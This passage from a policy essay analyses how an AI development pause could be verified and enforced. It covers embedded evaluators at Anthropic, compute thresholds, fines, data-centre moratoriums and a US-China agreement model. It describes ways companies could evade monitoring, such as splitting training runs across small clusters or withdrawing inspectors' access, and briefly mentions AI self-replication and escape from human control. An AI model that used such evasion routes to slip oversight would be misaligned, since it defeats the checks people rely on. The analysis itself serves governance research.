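Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Scher points to a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the US regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

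METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already begun such work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. The terms gave Anthropic broad rights to remove information from the findings. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the narrower rights Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI described its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November.

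| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, August to October study | Internal data, documents and staff interviews | METR can say that Anthropic removed information and whether its findings depended on it | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic and METR, October terms | Laptops, office space and internal tools for six people, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
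| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November terms | Work within an agreed scope | Each assessor publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

The first study shows why these terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But it also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give it the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

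Redactions may do less damage to a check on a pause than to an estimate of how fast research is going. The public needs a lot of evidence to judge such an estimate, but a competitor checking a pause mainly needs to know whether anyone has run forbidden training. METR could report that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. To check a slowdown, the evaluator would need to publish how much research was happening, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive.

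METR has already shown that a reviewer with private access can find things the public can't. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such disagreements would matter a great deal if crossing a threshold were supposed to trigger a pause.

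Critics doubt that METR could stop a company that wanted to cheat. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The lack of authority matters most for a pause, because a company about to break its promise could first end METR's access. But ending access would itself warn competitors. A contract could strengthen that warning by requiring the company to announce any loss of access within a day.

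Companies can also decline to work with an evaluator at all. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A pause that let each company choose its own inspectors would give competitors little reassurance.

Who pays the evaluators also affects whether others believe them. METR took no payment for its study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that will also put evaluators inside Anthropic, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with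 Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" company commitments, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science. The lack of a settled measure is a strong objection to any rule that depends on how dangerous a model is, such as a cap on monthly risk. It matters less for a full pause, because an evaluator can check whether a training run is happening without knowing how dangerous the resulting model would be.

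### How a compute threshold wears out

Many proposals ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban runs above a trillion trillion operations, about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. Two other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at nearly 50 times GPT-4's total. Any of these limits would become outdated as algorithms improved, because companies could train equally capable models with less computation.

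Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a project needs C chips today and algorithms improve a-fold a year, it will need C / aᵗ chips after t years. It therefore shrinks to D chips after

t = ln(C / D) / ln(a)

Inspectors with satellites would probably find a dangerous project that needed 100,000 H100s today, unless its owner hid it well. The table shows how long it would take until the same project needed only 10,000 chips, the level at which detection starts to fail, and then only 1,000.

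| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The highest rate might be unlikely during a pause, because most researchers would have stopped work. But a limit on training runs alone would not make them stop, and Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. More efficient chips cause a related problem, because they let a site small enough to escape notice hold more compute.

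Regulators could lower the compute ceiling as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. Lowering the ceiling would keep the rule up to date but make it harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

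Companies could also evade a threshold by spreading a training run across many sites. The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s. A developer with 10,000 chips could split them into about 670 clusters of 15 and connect them over the internet. Training would be slower because the clusters would exchange data over long distances, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to make distributed training more efficient. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects a skilled adversary might evade these measures.

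He would also discourage selling chips to small buyers and offer them computing time from large data centres instead. That would let many people use AI while keeping the chips where inspectors could find them. But it would strengthen the largest cloud companies, and small buyers might reasonably dislike that.

A threshold on training does not help once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and its files may take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can yet prove that they have deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on even small clusters, especially if the model could do AI research. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare early, since they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. His institute supports a halt, but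 his argument also applies to a government that only wants to keep the option to pause.

### What inspection costs in secrets and security

A company gives up fairly little by letting inspectors count its chips, because competitors can already estimate much of its capacity from construction permits, satellite images and financial reports. Checking what the chips do is riskier for the company because the code may reveal how it trains its models. If an inspector leaked a valuable method, competitors would catch up, and anyone who wanted to cheat would need fewer chips, which could make the pause harder to verify.

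Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a digital key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An inspectorate that held the secrets of every frontier company would attract more capable attackers, including governments.

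Inspectors can reduce these risks by working on the company's own machines and taking away only their conclusions, but competitors then can't check the evidence and must trust the inspectors. Automated code review offers a similar compromise, though each side would have to trust the software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If two teams could run the same test separately and reach the same answer, a competitor would need to trust each of them less.

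Some methods would also affect people outside the companies. Scher warns that governments could use research monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. This risk is small for whistleblower channels but much greater for monitoring software on researchers' computers, polygraph tests and screening of customers' conversations. A limit on building requires none of these intrusive measures.

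## Could a law bind the companies, and should it limit construction as well as research?

Each company that interrupted its training in 2026 decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. A law could take both decisions away from the companies. Dario Amodei gave the main reason for such a law when he wrote that, even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

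### What a law adds to a promise

When one company promises to slow down, its competitors can carry on. A law applies to all of them at once, but its penalty must be large enough. In the two-company game described earlier, a company gains 1 by racing rather than slowing down if its rival slows down, and 2 if its rival races. Let f be the average penalty for racing, allowing for the chance of escaping detection.

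If the penalty f is more than 1, neither company gains by breaking a joint slowdown. But if f is less than 2, each company will still race when it expects the other to, because racing is then worth 2 − f more than slowing down alone. Once f is more than 2, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty that only just cancels the gain from cheating therefore leaves the companies dependent on trust, and it would have to be about twice as large to remove that dependence.

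A law can also require companies to give inspectors access, which METR has at Anthropic only by agreement. Refusing access would then be an offence, so regulators could act before they had proof of forbidden training.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his proposals for a federal law on 30 November 2026. He wants Congress to:

- require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
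- make testing by government agencies or licensed outside testers compulsory, and let the government block any release, internal use or training that poses an unacceptable risk;
- require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators;
- set a speed limit that prevents recursive self-improvement without human involvement;
- moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

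In June, Amodei had focused on compulsory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the legislative framework Anthropic proposed that month, which included power to block risky models, penalties for false statements, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient one. Under the White House accord, by contrast, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, TechSpot reports.

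The power to block training matters most for a pause, because it covers models that a company never releases. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process before they use this power, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That is reasonable, but a company could finish a training run before the process ended, unless the law let officials suspend the run first.

The speed limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*. A regulator could extend the wait. If such models appeared every six months, a 60-to-90-day wait would take up a third to a half of the time between them, compared with 8% for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

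Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

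A company loses little by waiting a short time, so a short wait is easier to comply with than a pause. If a regulator extended the wait long enough to change the course of research, companies would also gain more by breaking it. Some companies may already value the work the rule would delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

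A law also has to cover everyone who could get ahead. Anthropic's June framework set a threshold of 10 trillion trillion operations of training compute, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. David Sacks objected that this could cover smaller developers. But Radar Digital points out that the rules would apply only to companies that also had AI revenue above $500 million, or research spending above $1 billion a year. These conditions answer most of Sacks's objection, but they would also exempt a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model.

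### Sanders's bill to force a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill in September. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and review procedures. People who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary does not define this term, which usually means dissolving the company.

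Prison would deter some people whom a fine would not, such as the executives of a nearly bankrupt company, where a fine would fall on the creditors. Dissolution is a less believable threat because it would cut off every customer of the company, and a government that relied on the company's models would have good reason to choose a lighter penalty.

The pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. An administration that disliked the pause could meet the condition quickly by setting up a weak agency with lenient rules, while one that wanted a longer pause could delay creating the agency. The definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies would probably spend years in court over whether their existing models qualified, especially since the agency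 would supervise the destruction of any that did.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, including the Schiff–Banks bill on antitrust. Democrats will then control both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be a top priority.

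President Trump could still veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects vetoes and thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen that their inaction has hurt them.

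### Moratoriums on data centres

Most moratoriums on data centres are about electricity, water and local objections. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide one. The order pauses environmental permits for the largest projects, according to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*. A month earlier, the state legislature had passed a bill to freeze permits for 12 months, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Maine's legislators approved a moratorium before New York did, but their governor vetoed it.

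In March, Sanders had introduced a U.S. Senate bill with a different purpose, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its opening findings quote warnings about AI from Amodei, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, along with the 2023 pause letter.

| | New York's order | Sanders's federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | New data centres that need more than 50 megawatts | Any site used for AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips |
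| Sites already under construction | Those with permits can presumably continue | Must stop |
| Upgrades to existing sites | Not the target | Must stop |
| Main reasons | Electricity grid, water, air quality and climate | Danger from AI, lost jobs, and local costs |
| When it ends | After up to a year | When Congress passes laws that meet the bill's conditions and expressly end the moratorium |

New York's order halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is little more than 1% of what five technology companies plan to spend on infrastructure in 2026, and they can build in another state. The order also gives competitors no assurance about AI research. A company that paid for its own grid connection and recycled its water would satisfy New York's concerns while developing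 AI as fast as before.

Sanders's bill would close two of the gaps in an ordinary ban on new sites. It would stop construction that has already begun, so it would take effect within weeks instead of a year or more. It would also stop upgrades, so companies couldn't fill their existing buildings with newer chips. But the bill sets no fine for violations. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits, though a refused permit would matter little to a company that already had the data centre it wanted.

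Before the moratorium could end, Congress would have to require federal review of AI products before release. It would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, let affected communities reject data centres, and set strong labour standards for construction. These conditions attract supporters who care little about superintelligence. Those supporters might accept a deal that provides cheaper electricity and union jobs but omits the safety review.

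Public support for restricting data centres is strong. In the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them, and a Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict data centres (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). If enough states acted, compute might grow more slowly even without a law on AI risk. But competitors couldn't rely on these limits for a pause, because each state would lift its own for local reasons.

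### What regulators can already stop

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), it may request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

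None of this is a direct order to stop training. The Commission might request a halt to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a danger to the EU as a whole. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules apply to companies that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. A company that kept a model for its own research could argue that it had never placed that model on the market.

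The Commission also has few people to enforce the Act. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a corporate blog post.

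California's main frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, gives the state no power to halt training. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A promise to pause therefore has some legal force in California if the company writes it into its framework. But the company can amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and $1 million is less than Anthropic takes in every ten minutes at its third-quarter rate.

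California may become stricter with AI companies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies its frontier AI law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### What a fine would deter

If breaking a legal pause carried the EU's maximum fine, a company with €50 billion in annual sales would risk €1.5 billion. Whether that would deter it depends on what a few months' lead is worth. Nobody knows, so the table shows results for several values. Under the table's assumptions, the company keeps 40% of any extra sales as profit and makes a quarter of its sales in Europe, so a year's ban from the European market would cost it €5 billion in profit, more than three times the fine.

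| Extra sales the lead brings | Value of the lead | Detection chance needed: fine alone | Fine and a year's ban from Europe | Fine and an order never to use the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.5 billion | €1 billion | 67% | 15% | 40% |
| €5 billion | €2 billion | No chance is high enough | 31% | 57% |
| €15 billion | €6 billion | No chance is high enough | 92% | 80% |
| €50 billion | €20 billion | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 93% |

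The fine alone deters a company only if the lead is worth less than €1.5 billion. Anthropic's figures suggest that a lead could easily be worth more than the fine. At its third-quarter rate, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. By the earlier estimate, falling six weeks behind would cost Anthropic about 16% of its revenue in each later quarter, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the same rate.

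An order never to use the new model is different because it takes away the gain. If F is the fine, a company that is caught loses F and also G, the value of its lead. The compliance condition (G ≤ p × L) becomes

G ≤ p × (F + G)

Detection no longer has to be certain to deter cheating, however valuable the lead is. In practice, the confiscation order would have to come before the company had profited from the model. Confiscating everything the company had learned would also be hard, because its researchers would remember which methods worked.

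Several penalties together deter more than any one of them. With the 52% chance of detection in the previous section's example, the fine, the European ban and the order against using the model would together deter a company from pursuing a lead worth up to about €7 billion. But the company has to believe that each order would be imposed. European businesses that had built their operations on its models would object strongly to a ban. If the company thought the Commission had only a one in four chance of imposing the ban, the loss it expected from the fine and the ban would fall from €6.5 billion to €2.75 billion.

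A much larger fine would be simpler. The laboratory in the earlier examples gained $13 billion by breaking a pause. If the chance of detection were 50%, deterring the laboratory would take a fine of $26 billion, or 38% of a year's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. No regulator has yet fined a technology company close to that share of its revenue for breaking an AI law.

### Would governments keep their own word?

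A government that passes a law to pause AI is also making a promise, and it faces the same problem as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. It may intend to keep the pause in place when it passes the law, but a year later suppliers may be close to bankruptcy, builders out of work, and an election approaching. Companies that expect the government to relent will keep their research teams ready and order more chips.

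Lobbying is the first pressure on such a law. Sanders told the Senate that technology companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on campaign contributions and lobbying. A company can support a law in public while its lobbyists argue for narrower definitions, longer deadlines or a smaller budget for the regulator. These changes attract less attention than repeal but can weaken the law almost as much.

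Yicai reports that the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. These postponements give companies a reason to hope for a delay, but they don't prove that the EU would abandon a pause, since its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

Federal laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, because both require the House, the Senate and normally the president to agree. A statute therefore binds later governments better than an executive order such as New York's, which a governor can withdraw alone. But an administration that opposes a pause can weaken it without repealing it, by leaving posts at the regulator empty, granting exemptions or declining to prosecute.

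This matters less when more people can enforce the law. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reports. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). State prosecutors and injured people could then sue even if the federal government had lost interest. A federal law that overrode state laws would remove one of these safeguards, and a company that wanted to resume would need to persuade only one government.

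Landowners and developers might demand compensation for a halt to construction. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes treat a severe restriction as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A temporary ban on data centres would probably survive similar claims, although courts would look at each case. Claims against Sanders's moratorium would be stronger because it has no end date and would leave buildings half-finished. A limit on research would invite fewer claims because data-centre owners could still sell their computing time.

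Jobs and tax revenue would create local pressure against limits on construction. Construction workers lose pay as soon as a site closes, and towns that expected new tax revenue have to change their budgets. The people who benefit from a safer AI industry are spread across the country and may never notice the law's benefits. The government could also acquire a financial interest in avoiding a pause. In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held their shares, a pause that lowered share prices would cost the public money.

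Companies could also threaten to move abroad. Sanders's data-centre bill would address this by banning the export of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would slow the construction of replacement sites, but it would also hurt American chipmakers and allies who had no part in the race. Research is easier to move than a data centre, since a company can rent existing computing time overseas. A research limit would therefore need to cover American companies' research anywhere, as well as all research done in the United States.

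President Trump's policy makes any threat to halt construction hard to believe. When he announced the voluntary accord in September, he said communities would oppose data centres only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor", TechSpot reports. A government can promote construction and ask companies to be careful with research without contradicting itself, and the Institute for Progress wants roughly that. But the government would need to show that it was willing to stop the research if necessary, which an accord without penalties does not do.

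### Limiting research, construction or both

A law that limits only construction would do little for a pause, because companies could still use their existing chips for research. It might help slightly by shifting some of those chips from research to customers. As demand for computing time grew and supply did not, prices would rise, and companies would give up more revenue with every chip they kept for research. But a company that expected research to give it a decisive lead would probably accept that loss.

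The table compares a limit on research alone with a limit on both research and construction. It extends the earlier laboratory example, in which compute grows 2.5-fold a year and being caught costs $30 billion, to the end of a two-year pause. Under a ban on new sites, sites already under construction open during the first year, and then compute stops growing.

| Law | Compute after two years | Gain from cheating | Detection chance needed | Loss of monthly value to customers |
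|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research limit only | 6.3× | $32.5 billion | No chance is high enough | None |
| Research limit and a ban on starting new sites | 2.5× | $20.6 billion | 69% | 37% |
| Research limit and a halt to all construction and upgrades | 1× | $13.0 billion | 43% | 60% |

A complete halt makes the promise much easier to enforce, but by the end of the second year customers get less than half the value they would otherwise have had. The ban on new sites is a compromise, but the 69% it requires is still above the 52% that the inspectors in the previous section achieved, so it would need a larger penalty or better inspection to work. The ban also has to begin early, because a data centre takes a year or more to build. Lawmakers who want fewer chips in the second year have to stop companies from starting sites in the first, before anyone knows whether the pause will last that long.

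| | Research limit | Construction limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Delays better models, but existing services can grow | Raises prices for everyone who uses AI, and costs builders and chipmakers work | Highest, since both improvement and growth stop |
| Ease of enforcement | Hard, because inspectors need access to machines and records | Easy for large sites | Easier than a research limit alone, because inspectors have fewer chips to account for |
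| Durability | Weakens as companies add chips, but creates fewer immediate losers | Popular with local voters, but at risk once companies meet their local demands | The gain from cheating grows least, but opposition grows fastest |

A law could also let construction continue but grant permits for new AI data centres only to companies that agree to accept inspectors, register their chips and install monitoring hardware once it is reliable. Customers would keep getting more computing power, and builders would keep their jobs. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, most of a company's chips would be at monitored sites within a year. This would raise the chance of detecting cheating but would not reduce the gain from it, so it suits a pause of about a year better than a long one.

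For a longer pause, the government would probably need to restrict new sites too, and would have to withstand the opposition that followed. It could reduce that opposition by compensating workers and towns from the start. Lawmakers could also write the construction limit into the original statute, to take effect automatically after a set number of months unless Congress voted to lift it. Companies would then know in advance which projects were at risk, and Congress would not have to pass a new restriction during the pause.

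## Could a slowdown survive rivalry between the United States and China?

A national law can bind every AI company in the country, but foreign competitors can keep developing AI. Opponents of an American slowdown often say that it would give China the lead. Even if they are wrong, this objection makes a pause less credible, because officials in Washington who expect Chinese developers to overtake a paused American industry will want to end the pause early.

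### How long could the United States wait?

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The American lead in hardware looks larger. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It calls that lead fragile because American projects face limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition while China works to close the gap.

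In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan explains why catching up with a leader that has stopped can take twice as long as the lead suggests. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month. If G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying, it catches up after

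T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind. Each month, it gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap by copying. It would catch up in 12 months. Its initial pace of 16.6 points a month would close the gap in six months, but copying adds less as the gap shrinks.

In Gan's main scenario, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from copying. Nobody has measured this share, which Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's estimates. If Chinese companies rely more on their own research, the United States has less time before they catch up. With no copying, a follower six months behind would catch up in six months.

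A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In the same scenario, it stays ahead while using as little as about 0.9% of its compute for capability research. By the end, though, its lead would be almost gone, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

The United States could also try to widen the gap. IFP wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Gan's scenarios suggest such measures would delay catch-up by only about 1.5 to 3 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9. He does not estimate what either would cost or whether it is feasible. Export controls may also make China less willing to negotiate.

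A one-year lead gives the United States enough room for a short pause, but the pause might not be worth keeping. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with its research chips moved to safety work, would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%, because the follower keeps going. An American official who expected the smaller reduction would have little reason to resist pressure to resume.

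### Chinese positions

The Chinese government's public documents support human control of AI, but also more computing power. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains, evidently referring to American export controls. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 called for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity around the world. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither document proposes a pause, and a limit on dangerous research would fit both much better than a limit on building data centres.

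In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is similar to the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. However, the Chinese scientists could not commit their government or any company to the red lines.

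Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. A Chinese developer in that position might welcome a deal that gave it more chips, but would probably resist one that froze each country's compute at its present level.

Americans disagree about whether China would sign an agreement. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan for one, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China shares American worries about AI and is also losing the race, so it would benefit from an agreement that enforced parity. Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026) relays the opposite view from two commentators, who think China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that kept it behind, while the United States would insist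 on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that there may be no terms both would accept, but notes that other deals looked impossible until shortly before they were signed. The American lead therefore gives China a reason to want an agreement and the United States a reason to refuse an equal one.

### An agreement with a clock

Gan also models a joint pause in which a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop capability research for three years but continue safety research and add compute. Neither gains on the other as long as both comply. But the longer a country waits before secretly restarting, the faster it can work, because it has more chips. The other country must discover the breakout and restart its own research before it loses its position, and the time it has to do this is its response window. When the follower cheats, the window is the follower's catch-up time minus any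 delay in restarting.

These are the values that Gan chose for his example, before the cost of inspections:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0, which is 2.2 less than it would get from successful cheating. By the compliance condition (G ≤ p × L), the agreement holds if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. That is a low threshold, and a 32% chance of discovery protects neither country very well, since a cheater would still succeed about two times in three.

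Inspectors have to reach that 32% within the response window. If they would make m discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). They therefore need m = 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 × m, which comes to about 10.3/w. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), and will pay no more than that for inspections. The agreement can therefore work only if

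10.3 / w ≤ 1.5

which means a window of at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

With these numbers, the countries have reason to cooperate until month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8, when too little of the three-year pause would remain for a secret programme to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

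Small changes can move the limit by many months. It falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 either if the leader needs two months to restart its research or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. It rises to month 25.5 if the follower promises to match the leader's safety research and inspectors check that it does, because cooperation is then less risky and worth more to both.

The agreement is harder to sustain when the countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and no need to copy, catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, two such countries could never reach an agreement. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

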